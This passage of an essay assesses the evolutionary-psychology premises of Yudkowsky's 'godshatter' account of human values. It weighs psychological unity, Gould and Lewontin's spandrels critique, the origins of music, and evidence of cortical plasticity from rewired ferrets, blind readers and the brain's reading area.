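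The objection is correct for two genes, but it weakens quickly as the number of genes increases. With six genes at 20% each, a 5% benefit to people with the full set gives each gene an average advantage of $0.2^5 \times 5\%$, or 0.0016%. By a common rule of thumb, in a population of ten thousand breeding adults, luck matters more than selection once an advantage falls below about 0.005%. The two-gene case is also compatible with Tooby and Cosmides's account. If A keeps spreading, both genes become universal. If something holds A at 20%, B can still become universal, leaving A as a switch that determines who shows the trait.

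Selection can hold a gene variant at an intermediate frequency if the variant does better the rarer it is. For example, predators learn to look for the most common colour of prey, so prey with unusual colours survive more often, and several colours persist. In theory the same can happen with behaviour. "Hawks", which escalate fights, do well when most of the population are "doves", which back down, but they risk injury when most are hawks, so the two can coexist indefinitely. If human personalities were like this, there might be several human natures, each with its own set of desires.

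Yudkowsky allows one exception to psychological unity, that men and women may differ where selection pulled the sexes in opposite directions. Tooby and Cosmides also allow lasting variants that depend on one gene or a few, local adaptations such as adults' ability to digest milk, and alternative strategies that the same genes produce under different conditions. They claim only that two complicated designs cannot rest on two different sets of genes within one species. A commenter offered the giant cuttlefish as a counterexample, because some males court openly while others disguise themselves as females. That refutes Yudkowsky's wording, but Tooby and Cosmides can reply that every male may carry the genes for both tactics. A stronger counterexample to their claim would be a large block of genes so close together on a chromosome that reproduction seldom separates them. They concede that a few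 genes might be linked like this for a while, but say that nobody has observed it in humans for twenty or more genes that work together.

A further objection is that people differ in how strongly they feel the same emotions. I think this is the most serious objection for a theory of values, because Tooby and Cosmides agree with it. Another commenter gave the example of pity. Perhaps everyone has the capacity for it, but some people feel a great deal, most feel a moderate amount and psychopaths feel none. Tooby and Cosmides say much the same about aggression, where everyone has the mechanism but some people are more easily provoked. What a person does usually depends on which of several desires is stronger, so two people with exactly the same desires could disagree about nearly every hard choice. Shared mechanisms can also set people against each other, as when two mothers each want the only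 place at a school for their own child.

The universality argument therefore supports the godshatter account less than it seems to. It partly justifies the "we" in sentences like "we love our sons and daughters", because if love of one's children is a complex adaptation, nearly everyone should have it. But it doesn't show that this or any other motive is a complex adaptation. Yudkowsky writes that people in every known culture have the same basic emotions and show them with the same facial expressions, and he treats this as a startling confirmation of evolutionary biology. But people might also share a trait because they all learn it in similar circumstances. Nor can the argument help to decide between many specialised mechanisms and a few rewards with a powerful ability to learn, because a general ability to learn would also be a complex adaptation that everyone had.

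### Rewards in place of reasoning modules

Yudkowsky had read a lot of Tooby and Cosmides, but he used surprisingly little of their psychology to explain desire. The godshatter essay does not use the word "module" or describe anything like the cheater-detection procedure. The post on adaptation-executers describes a taste bud as "a molecular sensor connected to reinforcement circuitry". On this account, selection provides the sensor and the reward, and the rest is learned.

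Tooby and Cosmides propose that jealousy involves a "mental organ" that detects and weighs signs of infidelity. When the evidence is strong enough, it triggers coordinated thoughts, bodily responses and actions. Much of what the jealous person does comes from the organ's design. In Yudkowsky's version, by contrast, the inborn part might be no more than a pang of distress at losing a partner's attention, and the person would learn from experience what causes and relieves it.

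Yudkowsky's version is simpler, and it fits better with what is now known about how much a general learner can do. But it works much better for sugar, a chemical that a receptor on the tongue can detect, than for most of his other examples. There is no receptor for "forming strong alliances" or "discovering important truths". Before a brain can reward an alliance, it has to recognise one, which means telling a friend from someone who is being polite. Either selection built in that recognition, in which case it is a specialised mechanism of the kind Tooby and Cosmides had in mind, or the person learns it, in which case the inborn reward must have been for something simpler, such as a smile or a touch. Yudkowsky doesn't choose between these, though he describes human curiosity as a complex adaptation that responds to particular features of problems, which sounds like the first option. The more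 inborn rewards he lists, the more of Tooby and Cosmides's specialised mechanisms he needs. How much a short list could explain is a question about learned values.

### What each premise needs

Because the essay departs from the program in this way, refuting the program would not automatically refute the essay. The four premises about humans depend on the program to different degrees.

Premise 1, that selection favours genes by the single criterion of inclusive fitness, comes from population genetics. It is not a claim about minds, so even a biologist who thought most mental traits were accidents could accept it.

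Premise 2 makes two claims, and the second needs much more support than the first. The first is that selection did not give people the goal of spreading their genes. This requires no adaptationism, because people plainly don't pursue that goal, and it would be true even if every human desire were a by-product or came from culture. The second is that human motives respond to cues that correlated with fitness in ancestral environments. This requires some adaptationism, but a few inborn rewards and punishments are enough, and hardly anyone doubts that hunger, pain and sexual pleasure are adaptations. Neither claim requires people to have a specialised way of reasoning about any subject.

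Premise 3 relies most on Tooby and Cosmides's program. It derives the number of human motives from the number of specialised mechanisms, so as worded it requires many modules, at least in the loose sense of parts with a particular job. The evidence for such modules is thin outside a few cases, such as the aversion to incest. The essay could instead make the weaker claim that people have several inborn rewards and end up with many desires, by whatever route. This would keep the "thousand shards" but drop the claim that selection made each shard separately.

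The claim that selection produced minds with goals other than inclusive fitness doesn't depend on how many goals there are, so premise 3 could be false without affecting it. A creature whose only inborn reward was sweetness would have missed the target of inclusive fitness as completely as humans have. But if premise 3 were false, that would weaken the claim that human values are complicated, in the sense that writing them down would take a long list of inborn parts. Yudkowsky's essay conflates the two claims in the image of a splintered utility function, and readers who find the first one obvious can easily come away believing the second.

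Premise 4 is that general reasoning, once it evolved, served the motives that were already there. This requires at least one inborn reward that is older than human planning. It also requires planning to be fairly general, which a strict believer in modules would deny. The premise is less secure if learning and reasoning can also give people new things to want for their own sake. But ordinary observation is again enough to support the narrower point that reasoning did not replace the old motives with fitness. Evolutionary biologists understand inclusive fitness better than most people, and few of them have made it a goal.

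## Spandrels: the criticism that many traits are by-products

The claim that human motives respond to ancestral signs of fitness assumes that selection built those motives. Two Harvard biologists, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin, attacked this kind of assumption nearly three decades before the godshatter essay. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), they accused their colleagues of treating almost every feature of an organism as something selection made for a purpose.

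The spandrels of the title are tapering triangles beneath a dome in St Mark's in Venice. The dome rests on four round arches, and a triangle is left wherever two neighbouring arches meet at right angles. The triangles are a by-product of this design, and mosaicists used them for pictures. Each shows an evangelist above a man pouring one of the four biblical rivers from a pitcher. The pictures fit so well that a visitor might think the architect made the triangles to hold them. That would be reasoning like Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, who believed that noses exist to hold up spectacles.

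### Stories that cannot fail

Gould and Lewontin complain that adaptationists divide an organism into traits, think up a use for each one, and replace any use that turns out to be wrong with another. They say adaptationists rarely consider that a trait might not be for anything.

Gould and Lewontin's best example is about bluebirds. David Barash put a stuffed male near two nests while the resident male was away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards, at ten-day intervals. The first time, the returning male attacked the dummy and, to a lesser extent, his own mate. By the third time he had nearly lost interest. Barash concluded that males guard against raising another male's chicks and can relax once the eggs are laid. Gould and Lewontin suggest that the bird had learned the dummy wasn't a real rival. Barash could have checked by showing some males the dummy for the first time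 after laying, but he didn't. When other researchers repeated the experiment with a related species, the males never attacked their mates. The researchers then proposed that replacement mates are scarcer in their species, which let them explain both results as adaptations.

This is a fair complaint about how some biologists worked, but it isn't evidence that any particular trait is a by-product. To make that case, Gould and Lewontin need other explanations for how traits arise, and they list several.

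One is chance. A helpful new mutation usually disappears, because its first few carriers may die or fail to breed for unrelated reasons. If it gives them an advantage of $s$, then

$$P(\text{it spreads to everyone}) \approx 2s$$

so 98 out of 100 mutations with a 1% advantage are lost. Chance can also make a slightly harmful variant universal, especially in a small population. Growth is another source of traits without a purpose, since it links parts of the body to one another. *Tyrannosaurus* had tiny arms and its relatives had longer ones. The arms may have shrunk as a side effect of whatever enlarged the head and hind legs, even if the animal found some use for them. An organism can even fit its surroundings without selection having shaped the fit. Genetically identical parts of a coral colony grow into different shapes in different currents. Finally, a trait can start as a by-product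 and prove useful later, like the triangles in St Mark's.

Chance is a poor explanation for a trait as elaborate as parental love. The alternatives that threaten the godshatter account are linked growth and by-products, because the brain has many connected parts.

### Exaptation

In *Exaptation*, Gould and Vrba (1982) named a kind of trait that biologists had no word for. An exaptation is a trait that raises fitness in some role but arose for another reason, or for no reason. Darwin had already noticed that the unfused plates of a young mammal's skull help it through the birth canal, but that young birds and reptiles, which only have to get out of an egg, have them too.

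Complex traits usually mix the two. On one common account, feathers first kept small dinosaurs warm, larger feathers on the arms then helped them catch insects, and flight came later. The African black heron now shades shallow water with its wings while it fishes. This habit is probably an adaptation for fishing, but the wings are not.

Psychologists later borrowed the word "exaptation" and used it loosely. Buss, Haselton and colleagues (1998) point out in *Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels* that Gould himself sometimes applied it to traits with no effect on fitness, such as the ability to read. They reserve it for traits that acquired a second biological function, which leaves four cases.

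| Kind of trait | Why it arose | Later biological function | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | Selection for its function | Not needed | The umbilical cord |
| Co-opted adaptation | Selection for a different function | Yes | Feathers in flight |
| Co-opted spandrel | Side effect | Yes | The hollow in a snail's shell, where a few species keep their eggs |
| Functionless by-product | Side effect | No | The belly button |

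Buss and his colleagues also argue that anyone who calls a trait a by-product should name the adaptation it came with and explain why the two go together. Critics usually offer less than this. The belly button easily meets the standard because it is the scar left by the umbilical cord.

A by-product explanation can be as plausible as an adaptive one and still be wrong. Female spotted hyenas have a clitoris the size of the male's penis. Hyenas sniff each other's genitals when they meet, and the zoologist Hans Kruuk inferred that the female's organ evolved for this greeting. Gould and Vrba thought it more likely that selection favoured large, dominant females, that male hormones produced them, and that the hormones enlarged the clitoris as a side effect. They admitted that the reverse was possible. In the 1990s, Christine Drea and her colleagues gave pregnant hyenas drugs that block these hormones.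 The hyenas' daughters still grew an enlarged clitoris, so male hormones are at most part of the explanation.

### The quarrel of 1997

In *Evolution*, an essay for the New York Review of Books, Gould (1997) used the argument against evolutionary psychology. He accepted that selection had enlarged the human brain, but compared it to a computer that a factory owner buys to do the payroll, which can also analyse measurements of snails and play tic-tac-toe without ever losing. He wrote that the brain must likewise be "bursting with spandrels". People cannot have evolved to read, because the brain reached its present size tens of thousands of years before writing existed. He thought religion was largely a spandrel too. Following Freud, he suggested that people invented it to cope with the knowledge that they would die, and nobody supposes that the brain grew to give them that knowledge.

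The comparison with a computer works better for abilities than for desires. A payroll computer can play tic-tac-toe, but it has no desire to. Most of Gould's many spandrels are things a brain could do, while godshatter consists of things people want. For a by-product to become a motive, something has to make it rewarding or make its absence painful. On Gould's account, fear of death does this for religion, but then much of the motivation comes from the fear, which may well be an adaptation.

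Steven Pinker replied in a letter that The New York Review of Books printed that October. Gould agreed that only selection can produce workable design like the eye's, with its many precisely arranged parts. Pinker argued that selection should therefore also explain much of the brain, which solves extremely hard engineering problems such as recognising faces, judging depth and keeping its owner out of danger. He added that Gould had the wrong by-product. A large brain uses a lot of energy and makes childbirth dangerous, so its size is presumably a by-product of selection for better thinking. He also argued that co-opting a by-product itself requires selection. Some snails keep their eggs in a hollow of their shell because selection has altered their bodies and nervous systems to make use of the space.

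Gould answered that a complex structure need not be adaptive, and that later improvement by selection doesn't change how a trait began. He was right on both points, but neither does much to weaken the case that the eye and depth perception are adaptations, since both are complex and very good at a particular job. Pinker was explaining the brain's machinery, whereas Gould was mostly talking about what people have since done with it, so they could both be right. Pinker even conceded a good deal to Gould, writing in his letter that the most popular view among evolutionary psychologists was that art, music, religion, science and dreams are spandrels. That list overlaps with Yudkowsky's, which includes music and the discovery of important truths.

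Tooby and Cosmides also wrote a letter in reply to Gould, and their position is clear from what they published before and after it. In 1990 they wrote that a system with many interdependent parts and a complex, useful output "cannot be explained as anything other than an adaptation" (quoted by the anthropologist Scott Atran in *Adaptationism for Human Cognition*, 2004). In the Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *Response to Coyne*, which answers a different critic, they call the idea that claims about adaptation are untestable an "urban legend" and maintain that researchers test hundreds of such claims every year.

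### Improbably good design

Their test, that an adaptation must do its job too well for the fit to be luck, goes back to the biologist George Williams in 1966. Buss and his colleagues list the signs as complexity, economy, efficiency, reliability, precision and functionality. They describe a claim of adaptation as a statement about probability, namely that the trait would be very unlikely to have these qualities if it were a by-product or an accident. If $A$ means that a trait is an adaptation, $B$ that it is a by-product and $D$ that it fits its supposed function as well as it does, then

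$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)}$$

The first ratio on the right is how common adaptations are compared with by-products, and the second is how much more likely a trait's fit to its function is if the trait is an adaptation. Gould wrote about the first and Pinker about the second. Suppose Gould was right and by-products outnumber adaptations by a thousand to one. If the eye's design is a billion times more likely under selection than as a by-product, the odds are still a million to one that the eye is an adaptation. But if a pleasure's fit to its supposed function is only ten times more likely under selection, the odds are a hundred to one that the pleasure is a by-product.

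But nobody knows what numbers to put in. Psychologists have also usually chosen a trait's function after seeing the trait, so a good fit is less surprising than it looks. Atran adds that snowflakes, crystals and coastlines are intricate but have no function, so complexity alone is not evidence of adaptation. Some versions of the test are also too lenient. Schmitt and Pilcher (2004), in *Evaluating evidence of psychological adaptation*, count a trait's presence in every member of a species as one possible sign of special design, but everybody has a belly button, which is a by-product of the umbilical cord.

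Reading shows a more serious weakness in treating good design as evidence of adaptation. Practised readers identify a printed word in a fraction of a second, cannot look at one without reading it, and all use roughly the same patch of the brain to do so. Because this skill is fast, precise, reliable and useful, an investigator who knew no history might well class it as an adaptation. But writing is only about five thousand years old, and most people could not read until recently. Learning can produce excellent design within one lifetime. Buss and his colleagues partly allow for this by requiring that an adaptation be inherited and develop reliably, but a skill will also develop reliably if everyone grows up needing to learn it.

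The test can also fail in the other direction, because a simple adaptation may show little design. The journalist Robert Wright had called the sweet tooth a classic adaptation to a world with fruit and no candy. Gould called this "pure guesswork", but other evidence supports it. Newborn babies like sugar before they have learned anything about food. Cats, which live on meat, have a broken copy of a gene needed to taste sugar, and several other meat-eating mammals have lost the ability independently. The ancestors of birds lost that gene as well, but Maude Baldwin and her colleagues found in 2014 that hummingbirds detect nectar with a modified version of the receptor that other birds use for savoury tastes. The ability to taste sugar thus tends to disappear in species that have no use for it, and hummingbirds, which feed on nectar, regained it through an exaptation. These findings don't depend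 on reconstructing a hunter-gatherer's diet. Atran thinks adaptationist reasoning does best with this sort of evidence, where researchers can trace a trait across related species.

### Whether the spandrels hold up the roof

Yudkowsky accused Gould of "deliberate misrepresentation of science" in *Beware of Stephen J. Gould*, posted a week before the godshatter essay. The accusation concerned a book about evolutionary progress, so it has no bearing on whether desires are by-products. He had given a better reply to the by-product criticism in his 2002 paper on general intelligence, where he wrote that the spandrels "are still holding the roof up".

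This is true of St Mark's. The triangles there are pendentives, curved surfaces that carry the weight of the dome down to the piers. Daniel Dennett, a philosopher and the main target of Gould's 1997 articles, had also pointed out that builders knew other ways to fill those corners and had to choose this one. Gould replied in *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype* that "spandrel" could cover any space left over by a design. The need to support a dome still doesn't explain why the evangelists are depicted on the pendentives.

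The reply is a good point about intelligence, because the origin of a part of human reasoning matters little to how intelligence works now. If a part began as a side effect and people came to depend on it, selection would have preserved and refined it from then on, and any account of intelligence would have to include it.

The reply is much less useful for a theory of desire. It covers only by-products that later acquired a function, and a passion for chess or opera may never have had one. It also invites the mistake that Gould and Lewontin warned against, of inferring a trait's origin from its present use. Someone who cannot read will struggle to find a job in most cities today, but reading had no use ten thousand years ago, before writing existed.

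### Music

Music is a good test case for these arguments because its function is not obvious. Pinker called it "auditory cheesecake" in *How the Mind Works* (1997). People like cheesecake because they evolved tastes for fat and sugar, which it combines in quantities not found in nature. Pinker thought that music likewise combines things the brain already responded to, including the rhythm and melody of speech, the sound of emotional cries, and the satisfaction of separating a mix of sounds by source. His explanation meets the standard that Buss and his colleagues set for by-products, since he identifies the original mechanisms and explains how music is connected to them. But it is hard to test, because almost any feature of music resembles something else that people hear.

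Two rival accounts appeared together in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2021. Samuel Mehr and colleagues, in *Origins of music in credible signaling*, argued that music evolved as a signal that is hard to fake. A group that can sing and dance in close time must have practised together, so strangers can infer from its performance that it would also be a capable ally or a dangerous enemy. A parent's singing shows a baby that the parent is nearby and paying attention, which the baby needs to know. Mehr's group had already tested this second idea. A father's genes should favour a more demanding baby than a mother's genes do, because her other children may have a different father. In people with Prader–Willi syndrome, certain genes that normally work only when they come from the father are inactive. If song satisfies a demand for attention, it should satisfy these people especially easily.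 When listening to music, 39 people with the syndrome did show a larger fall in heart rate than other people. The prediction was risky, which counts in its favour, but the sample was small, and the people with the syndrome also moved about more during the music.

Patrick Savage and colleagues, in *Music as a coevolved system for social bonding*, argued that making music together creates attachment. A steady beat lets dozens of people move and sing together, so music can bond more people at once than talking or grooming can. They suggested that people may first have invented music, and selection then favoured brains that got more out of it. Mehr and his colleagues objected that this doesn't explain why bonding should need music. If attachment to allies helped ancestors, selection could have produced it directly, and people who became attached to anyone who played music with them would sometimes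 choose bad allies. Savage's group can answer that selection works with what is available, but then it has to show that selection for bonding changed the brain, and that music doesn't merely exploit pleasures that were already there.

Later evidence has made the question harder. In 2022, a large team that included Mehr reported on recordings from 21 societies, in which people altered their voices in similar ways when they sang or spoke to infants, as they would if they shared an adaptation for soothing babies. But in 2025 Manvir Singh and Kim Hill described the Northern Aché of Paraguay, whom Hill had studied since 1977, and who don't dance and don't sing to their babies. Aché adults do sing, usually alone, and they calm infants with funny faces and playful talk. Singh and Hill think the group probably once had dancing and lullabies and lost them. Societies don't lose smiling in the same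 way. Still, people might have a disposition to sing to babies that emerges only when they see others do it, and Aché infants might find lullabies as soothing as other infants do if anyone sang them one.

Genetic differences don't show whether the enjoyment of music is an adaptation or a by-product either. A 2025 study of more than 9,000 Swedish twins attributed about 54% of the variation in how much people enjoy music to genes, and most of that genetic influence was separate from their general sensitivity to rewards and their ability to perceive music. But a by-product can vary for genetic reasons as easily as an adaptation can, as the shape of people's belly buttons presumably does.

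Singing to infants is the musical behavior most likely to be an adaptation, but the Aché report makes even that doubtful. Pinker's explanation is still the most plausible for other music. Much of what people now love about music would be a by-product on any of these accounts, because someone who cries at a string quartet while alone with headphones is not impressing a rival group, reassuring a baby or bonding with other people.

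### What by-products do to premise 3

If music is a by-product, no ancestral reward corresponds to it, contrary to what the godshatter essay implies. There were rewards for other things, and music happens to set several of them off. This breaks the step in premise 3 from many motives to many mechanisms. Ten inborn rewards can occur in

$$2^{10} - 1 = 1{,}023$$

different combinations. Most of these would not be anything that a person could want for its own sake, but the sum shows how little a long list of pleasures reveals about the number of mechanisms behind it.

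Explaining human values as by-products doesn't make them track fitness any more closely. A taste for sugar used to correlate with eating well, but a love of string quartets may never have correlated with anything that improved fitness. Selection does limit how harmful a by-product can be. If a mechanism raises its bearers' fitness by $b$ and has a side effect that lowers it by $c$, it can spread only while $b > c$, and any mutation that removed the side effect with little other loss of fitness would spread too. But this limit applies only to the conditions in which selection acted, so it doesn't protect people from side effects that first become harmful after a later invention, such as the casino.

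By-products also make the results of selection harder to predict. Gould and Vrba write that all exaptations "originate randomly with respect to their effects". A trait that begins as a side effect has no tendency to suit the use it is later put to. A biologist who knew only how early humans lived and that selection favours reproduction might have predicted hunger, lust and love of children. Researchers have even used this reasoning to predict some details of how people recognise their siblings, but it would not have led anyone to predict Bach's music.

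A by-product that is random with respect to its later use may still be partly predictable from the mechanism that produces it. Buss and his colleagues compare a by-product to the heat of a light bulb. Someone told only that a bulb is for producing light would have no reason to expect heat, but anyone who examined the filament would. In principle, someone with a sufficiently good description of the human ear, voice and reward circuitry might have predicted that people would enjoy something like music. They would need to know the mechanism, not just what selection favoured. Even then the forecast would be incomplete, because string quartets also depended on the invention of the violin.

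## Developmental plasticity as a criticism

Reading is learned, but it can look like an adaptation because years of practice make it fast and reliable and give it its own patch of brain. Critics who stress development think that much of the adult mind develops in a similar way. They accept that adult brains have specialised regions and that damage to one region can destroy a single ability. But they argue that growth and experience produce most of this specialisation, so a map of the adult brain can't be used as a list of adaptations. If they are right, the mechanisms that premise 3 attributes to natural selection are instead products of each person's development.

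### Ferrets that see with auditory cortex

The cortex is the folded outer layer of the brain. Signals from the eyes and ears reach it through separate relays in the thalamus, deep in the brain, and each relay feeds a different area of cortex. Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT changed this routing in newborn ferrets, whose brains are still very immature. The researchers cut the auditory relay off from the ears, and nerve fibres from the eyes grew into it. The auditory cortex, which they had left intact, now received signals from the eyes.

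Cells in normal visual cortex respond best to lines at a particular angle. Cells that prefer the same angle sit together, and in places the preferred angles fan out around a point like the blades of a pinwheel. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) reports the same arrangement in the auditory cortex of four rewired ferrets. The cells there were as selective for angle as those in the visual cortex of three normal ferrets, but the map was less orderly, with 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre instead of 4.5. Connections from a single site ran to about twelve separate patches, as in visual cortex, compared with about four in normal auditory cortex.

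Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes how Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur then tested whether such a ferret sees a light or hears it. They rewired only one side of each ferret's brain and trained the animal to go one way when a light appeared to its normal side and the other way when it heard a sound. They then showed it a light that only the rewired side could detect. If the ferrets had experienced this light as a noise, they should have responded as they did to sounds, but they went the way they had learned for lights. When the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the animals mostly stopped detecting these lights.

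The rewired cortex did not become a perfect visual cortex. The ferrets saw less fine detail through it than through the normal route, and the auditory relay kept its usual cell structure, according to *Connectivity-based structural and functional parcellation of the human cortex*. The Pallas Lab reports that any remaining auditory function in the rewired area was also impaired.

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, think that people have read too much into these experiments. The ferrets had the simple task of detecting a light, which did not require a map of angles. Sur's group had suggested that the main sensory areas perform similar operations on whatever input they get. Makin and Krakauer agree, and ask whether the experiment would have worked if the fibres had gone to the prefrontal cortex, which has a different structure. This is a good reason to doubt that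 any piece of cortex can take on any function. But it doesn't support the claim that the brain has hundreds of specialised mechanisms, because if seeing and hearing use much the same cortical procedure, the brain has fewer such mechanisms than a map of its areas suggests.

### Language in the visual cortex of blind people

Rewired ferrets are an artificial case, but blindness from birth deprives the visual cortex of its usual input without surgery. Researchers had known since the 1990s that this cortex becomes active when blind people read Braille. *Language processing in the occipital cortex of congenitally blind adults* (Bedny, Pascual-Leone and colleagues, 2011) tested whether the activity reflected language processing or just a response to touch, sound or effort.

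Bedny and colleagues scanned blind and sighted adults who were listening to stories or to speech played backwards. In the blind group, the left visual cortex responded more to the stories, even though the task with backward speech was much harder (people got 54% of the answers right, compared with 82% for stories). This is the opposite of what you'd expect if the region simply responded to effort. A second experiment added lists of words, lists of invented words, and "jabberwocky" sentences, which have normal grammar but invented words such as "florp". The blind participants' visual cortex responded both to the meanings of words and to the structure of sentences, as the usual language areas do. The researchers concluded that a region doesn't need special inborn circuitry to take part in language.

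Activity alone does not show that the region does anything useful, but disrupting it gives better evidence. According to *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation*, magnetic pulses over the visual cortex make people who went blind early worse at identifying Braille letters, but have no such effect on sighted people. One blind woman who was an expert Braille reader completely lost the ability to read it after a stroke damaged her visual cortex on both sides.

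Makin and Krakauer reply that the effect of a magnetic pulse can spread to other brain areas. In one experiment, pulses over the visual cortex disrupted Braille reading more than pulses over the area that senses the reading hand, which would be strange if the visual cortex were only helping with touch. They also argue that blindness strengthens connections that everyone has. Even in sighted people, some supposedly visual areas carry information about sounds and touch. *Massive cortical reorganization in sighted Braille readers* reports that sighted adults who learned Braille came to use their visual cortex to read it, and read less accurately when pulses disrupted one part of that cortex. The paper takes this as evidence that a normal adult brain can reorganise itself on a large scale, but Makin and Krakauer think such results suggest that the capacity was there all along. They also point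 to children born with cataracts that were removed years later, in some cases as late as age 12. These children had some sight immediately after surgery and even fell for a standard visual illusion, which is hard to explain if other functions had taken over their visual cortex.

A review by Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, finds evidence for both views. Some areas keep their original function but take a new kind of input. For example, the area that responds to visible motion in sighted people responds to moving sounds in blind people. Coarse features of the visual map persist even in people born without eyes. Responses to language and arithmetic are harder to explain this way, and Xiao and colleagues doubt that stronger versions of existing connections could account for them. Another group has proposed that the visual cortex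 of blind people responds to mental effort of any kind, because the same spots became more active whenever any of several tasks got harder. That may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't account for why Bedny's participants showed the strongest response to the easiest material.

The language result is the best human evidence that a brain region can contribute to a function very different from the one selection shaped it for. But the blind participants' usual language areas worked much as they do in sighted people, so the visual cortex had joined an existing language system rather than developing a new one.

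### The reading area

In people who can read, a small region on the underside of the left hemisphere of the brain responds more to written words than to other images. Damage to this region impairs reading. Writing is too recent for the region to have evolved for reading.

The visual word form area becomes specialised through experience. *Functional Connectivity Fingerprints of Emerging Reading Skill* describes the region as emerging within the first few weeks of reading lessons. In adults who never learned to read, the same region responds to letters no more than to faces or objects. A popular explanation, which *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex* calls the "neuronal recycling hypothesis", is that reading takes over circuits that would otherwise have recognised faces or objects.

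The brain's reading area is a serious problem for anyone who infers an adaptation from a specialised region. It meets several of Fodor's criteria for a module, including a fairly fixed location and a characteristic pattern of breakdown, but natural selection did not design it for reading.

On the other hand, reading settles in roughly the same place in almost everyone's brain, which we would have no reason to expect if the cortex were completely flexible. Li, Osher and colleagues (2020), in *Innate connectivity patterns drive the development of the visual word form area*, examined brain scans of babies less than a week old. Activity in the patch that would later respond to words was already more closely linked to the language areas than activity in neighbouring visual patches was. Ghuman, Fiez and Boring (2026), in *The reading brain*, suggest that such links might exist because, long before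 writing, people had to connect the sight of moving lips with speech sounds, and the sight of an object with its name. A reader makes the same two kinds of connection, from letters to sounds and from whole words to meanings. On this account, selection built the connections for older purposes, and they determine where the brain specialises for reading when a person learns to read.

### From flexible cortex to a theory of the mind

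In *Rethinking Innateness* (1996), the psychologist Jeffrey Elman and five colleagues based a general theory on the flexibility of the cortex. They distinguished three things that genes might fix. The first is knowledge itself, in the form of detailed connections between brain cells. The second is architecture, such as the number of layers in the cortex and the kinds of cell in each. The third is the timing of development. They argued that genes do a lot to fix architecture and timing but rarely put knowledge into the cortex.

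Elman had illustrated the importance of timing with a small neural network that learned to predict the next word in a sentence. The network failed when he trained it from the start on sentences full of nested clauses. It succeeded when he limited its memory at first and extended it gradually, as a child's memory grows. A developmental schedule could thus account for some of what others attributed to inborn grammar. But Douglas Rohde and David Plaut later found that similar networks learned just as well without the schedule, which weakens the example.

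Elman and his colleagues also doubted that the genome has room for so much knowledge. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, each worth at most two bits, while the brain has something like $10^{14}$ connections. That leaves

$$\frac{10^{14}\ \text{connections}}{6.2 \times 10^{9}\ \text{bits}} \approx 16{,}000$$

connections for every bit, so the genome cannot list them individually. Woodward and Cowie, in *The Mind is not (just) a System of Modules*, call an older version of this argument, which counts genes, "suggestive but not decisive". That is about right. The genome does not list the position of every cell in a hand either, and yet it reliably builds one, because a short rule can produce a great deal of structure. The calculation is a problem for inborn grammar or an inborn theory of other minds. It is much less of one for an inborn dislike of bitterness, which needs very little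 information.

Annette Karmiloff-Smith, one of Elman's co-authors, argued that modules are a result of development, not its starting point. Some of her evidence came from Williams syndrome, a genetic condition in which adults tend to speak much better than their other abilities would suggest. Many psychologists saw this as an intact language module in a damaged mind. In 1999 she and her colleagues compared people with Williams syndrome to people with Down's syndrome. Among adults, the Williams group had the better vocabulary but did worse with numbers. Among toddlers, the two groups understood about the same number of words, and the Williams group was better at noticing when the number of objects changed. If the syndrome had simply spared one module and damaged another, the toddlers should have shown the adult pattern. An early difference in one ability can change what a child attends to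 and practises, which can lead to different strengths years later.

Woodward and Cowie give an example of how a small inborn bias might lead to a specialised adult skill. Older structures beneath the cortex turn a newborn's gaze towards anything roughly like a face, and looking at faces feels good. The baby therefore sees many faces, and the cortex gradually develops circuits that recognise them well. A researcher who studied only adults might conclude that selection had designed the whole face-recognition system.

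David Buller and Valerie Hardcastle made this kind of argument against evolutionary psychology in 2000. The developing brain produces far more cells and connections than it keeps, and activity helps to decide which survive. Buller and Hardcastle concluded that the adaptation is the process that shapes the brain, and that the specialised circuits are its products. In *Adapting Minds*, Buller compared the brain to the immune system, which makes a huge variety of antibodies and multiplies the ones that work, instead of having one ready-made for every disease. The comparison is good but only partly supports Buller, because the immune system also has inborn receptors for molecules that many bacteria share, and these respond without previous exposure. A brain built on the same plan would have some inborn responses alongside its flexible ones.

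Developmental systems theory takes the argument furthest. Its best-known advocates, including Susan Oyama and Paul Griffiths, deny that genes contain a program that the environment merely carries out. An animal inherits an egg or womb, parents and a habitat as well as genes, and its traits develop from all of these together. A favourite example is Gilbert Gottlieb's experiments with mallards. Newly hatched ducklings go towards the call of a mallard mother and ignore a hen's, even if they have never heard either. This apparently instinctive preference depends on the ducklings hearing their own peeping before they hatch. Gottlieb found that ducklings he had silenced and isolated in the egg could not reliably tell the two calls apart.

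### Programs that expect an environment

In their primer, Tooby and Cosmides answer that babies are born without teeth, yet nobody thinks they learn to grow them. An adaptation may develop late, and it may need particular conditions to develop at all. Selection acts on developmental programs, including how those programs respond to the environment. A honeybee larva becomes a queen or a worker depending on what other bees feed it, and this flexibility is itself an adaptation. In 2003, when two developmental psychologists criticised evolutionary psychology on grounds similar to Oyama's, Tooby, Cosmides and H. Clark Barrett replied that selection in effect shapes two inheritances, the genes and the features of the world that the genes have come to depend on.

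Gottlieb's findings on ducklings are consistent with this view. Every duckling in an ordinary nest hears itself peep, so an evolved response could depend on the peeping just as it depends on oxygen. Human kin detection would similarly depend on experience. People who never see their mother nursing a baby develop different feelings from those who do, but the response to that sight could still be an adaptation.

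The reply shows that flexibility is not evidence against adaptation, but it doesn't show how specialised the adaptations are. Tooby and Cosmides need programs like the duckling's, which is open to one kind of experience and produces one kind of result. A cortex that can learn to recognise faces, written words or whatever else a person spends years looking at is also an evolved program open to the environment, but it fits their critics' view much better. Woodward and Cowie complain that evolutionary psychologists acknowledge learning in their official statements but assume tight genetic control when they describe particular modules. To answer this, evolutionary psychologists have to show that development prepares people for a specific outcome, such as disgust at sex with a sibling, and that people would not learn a different outcome as easily.

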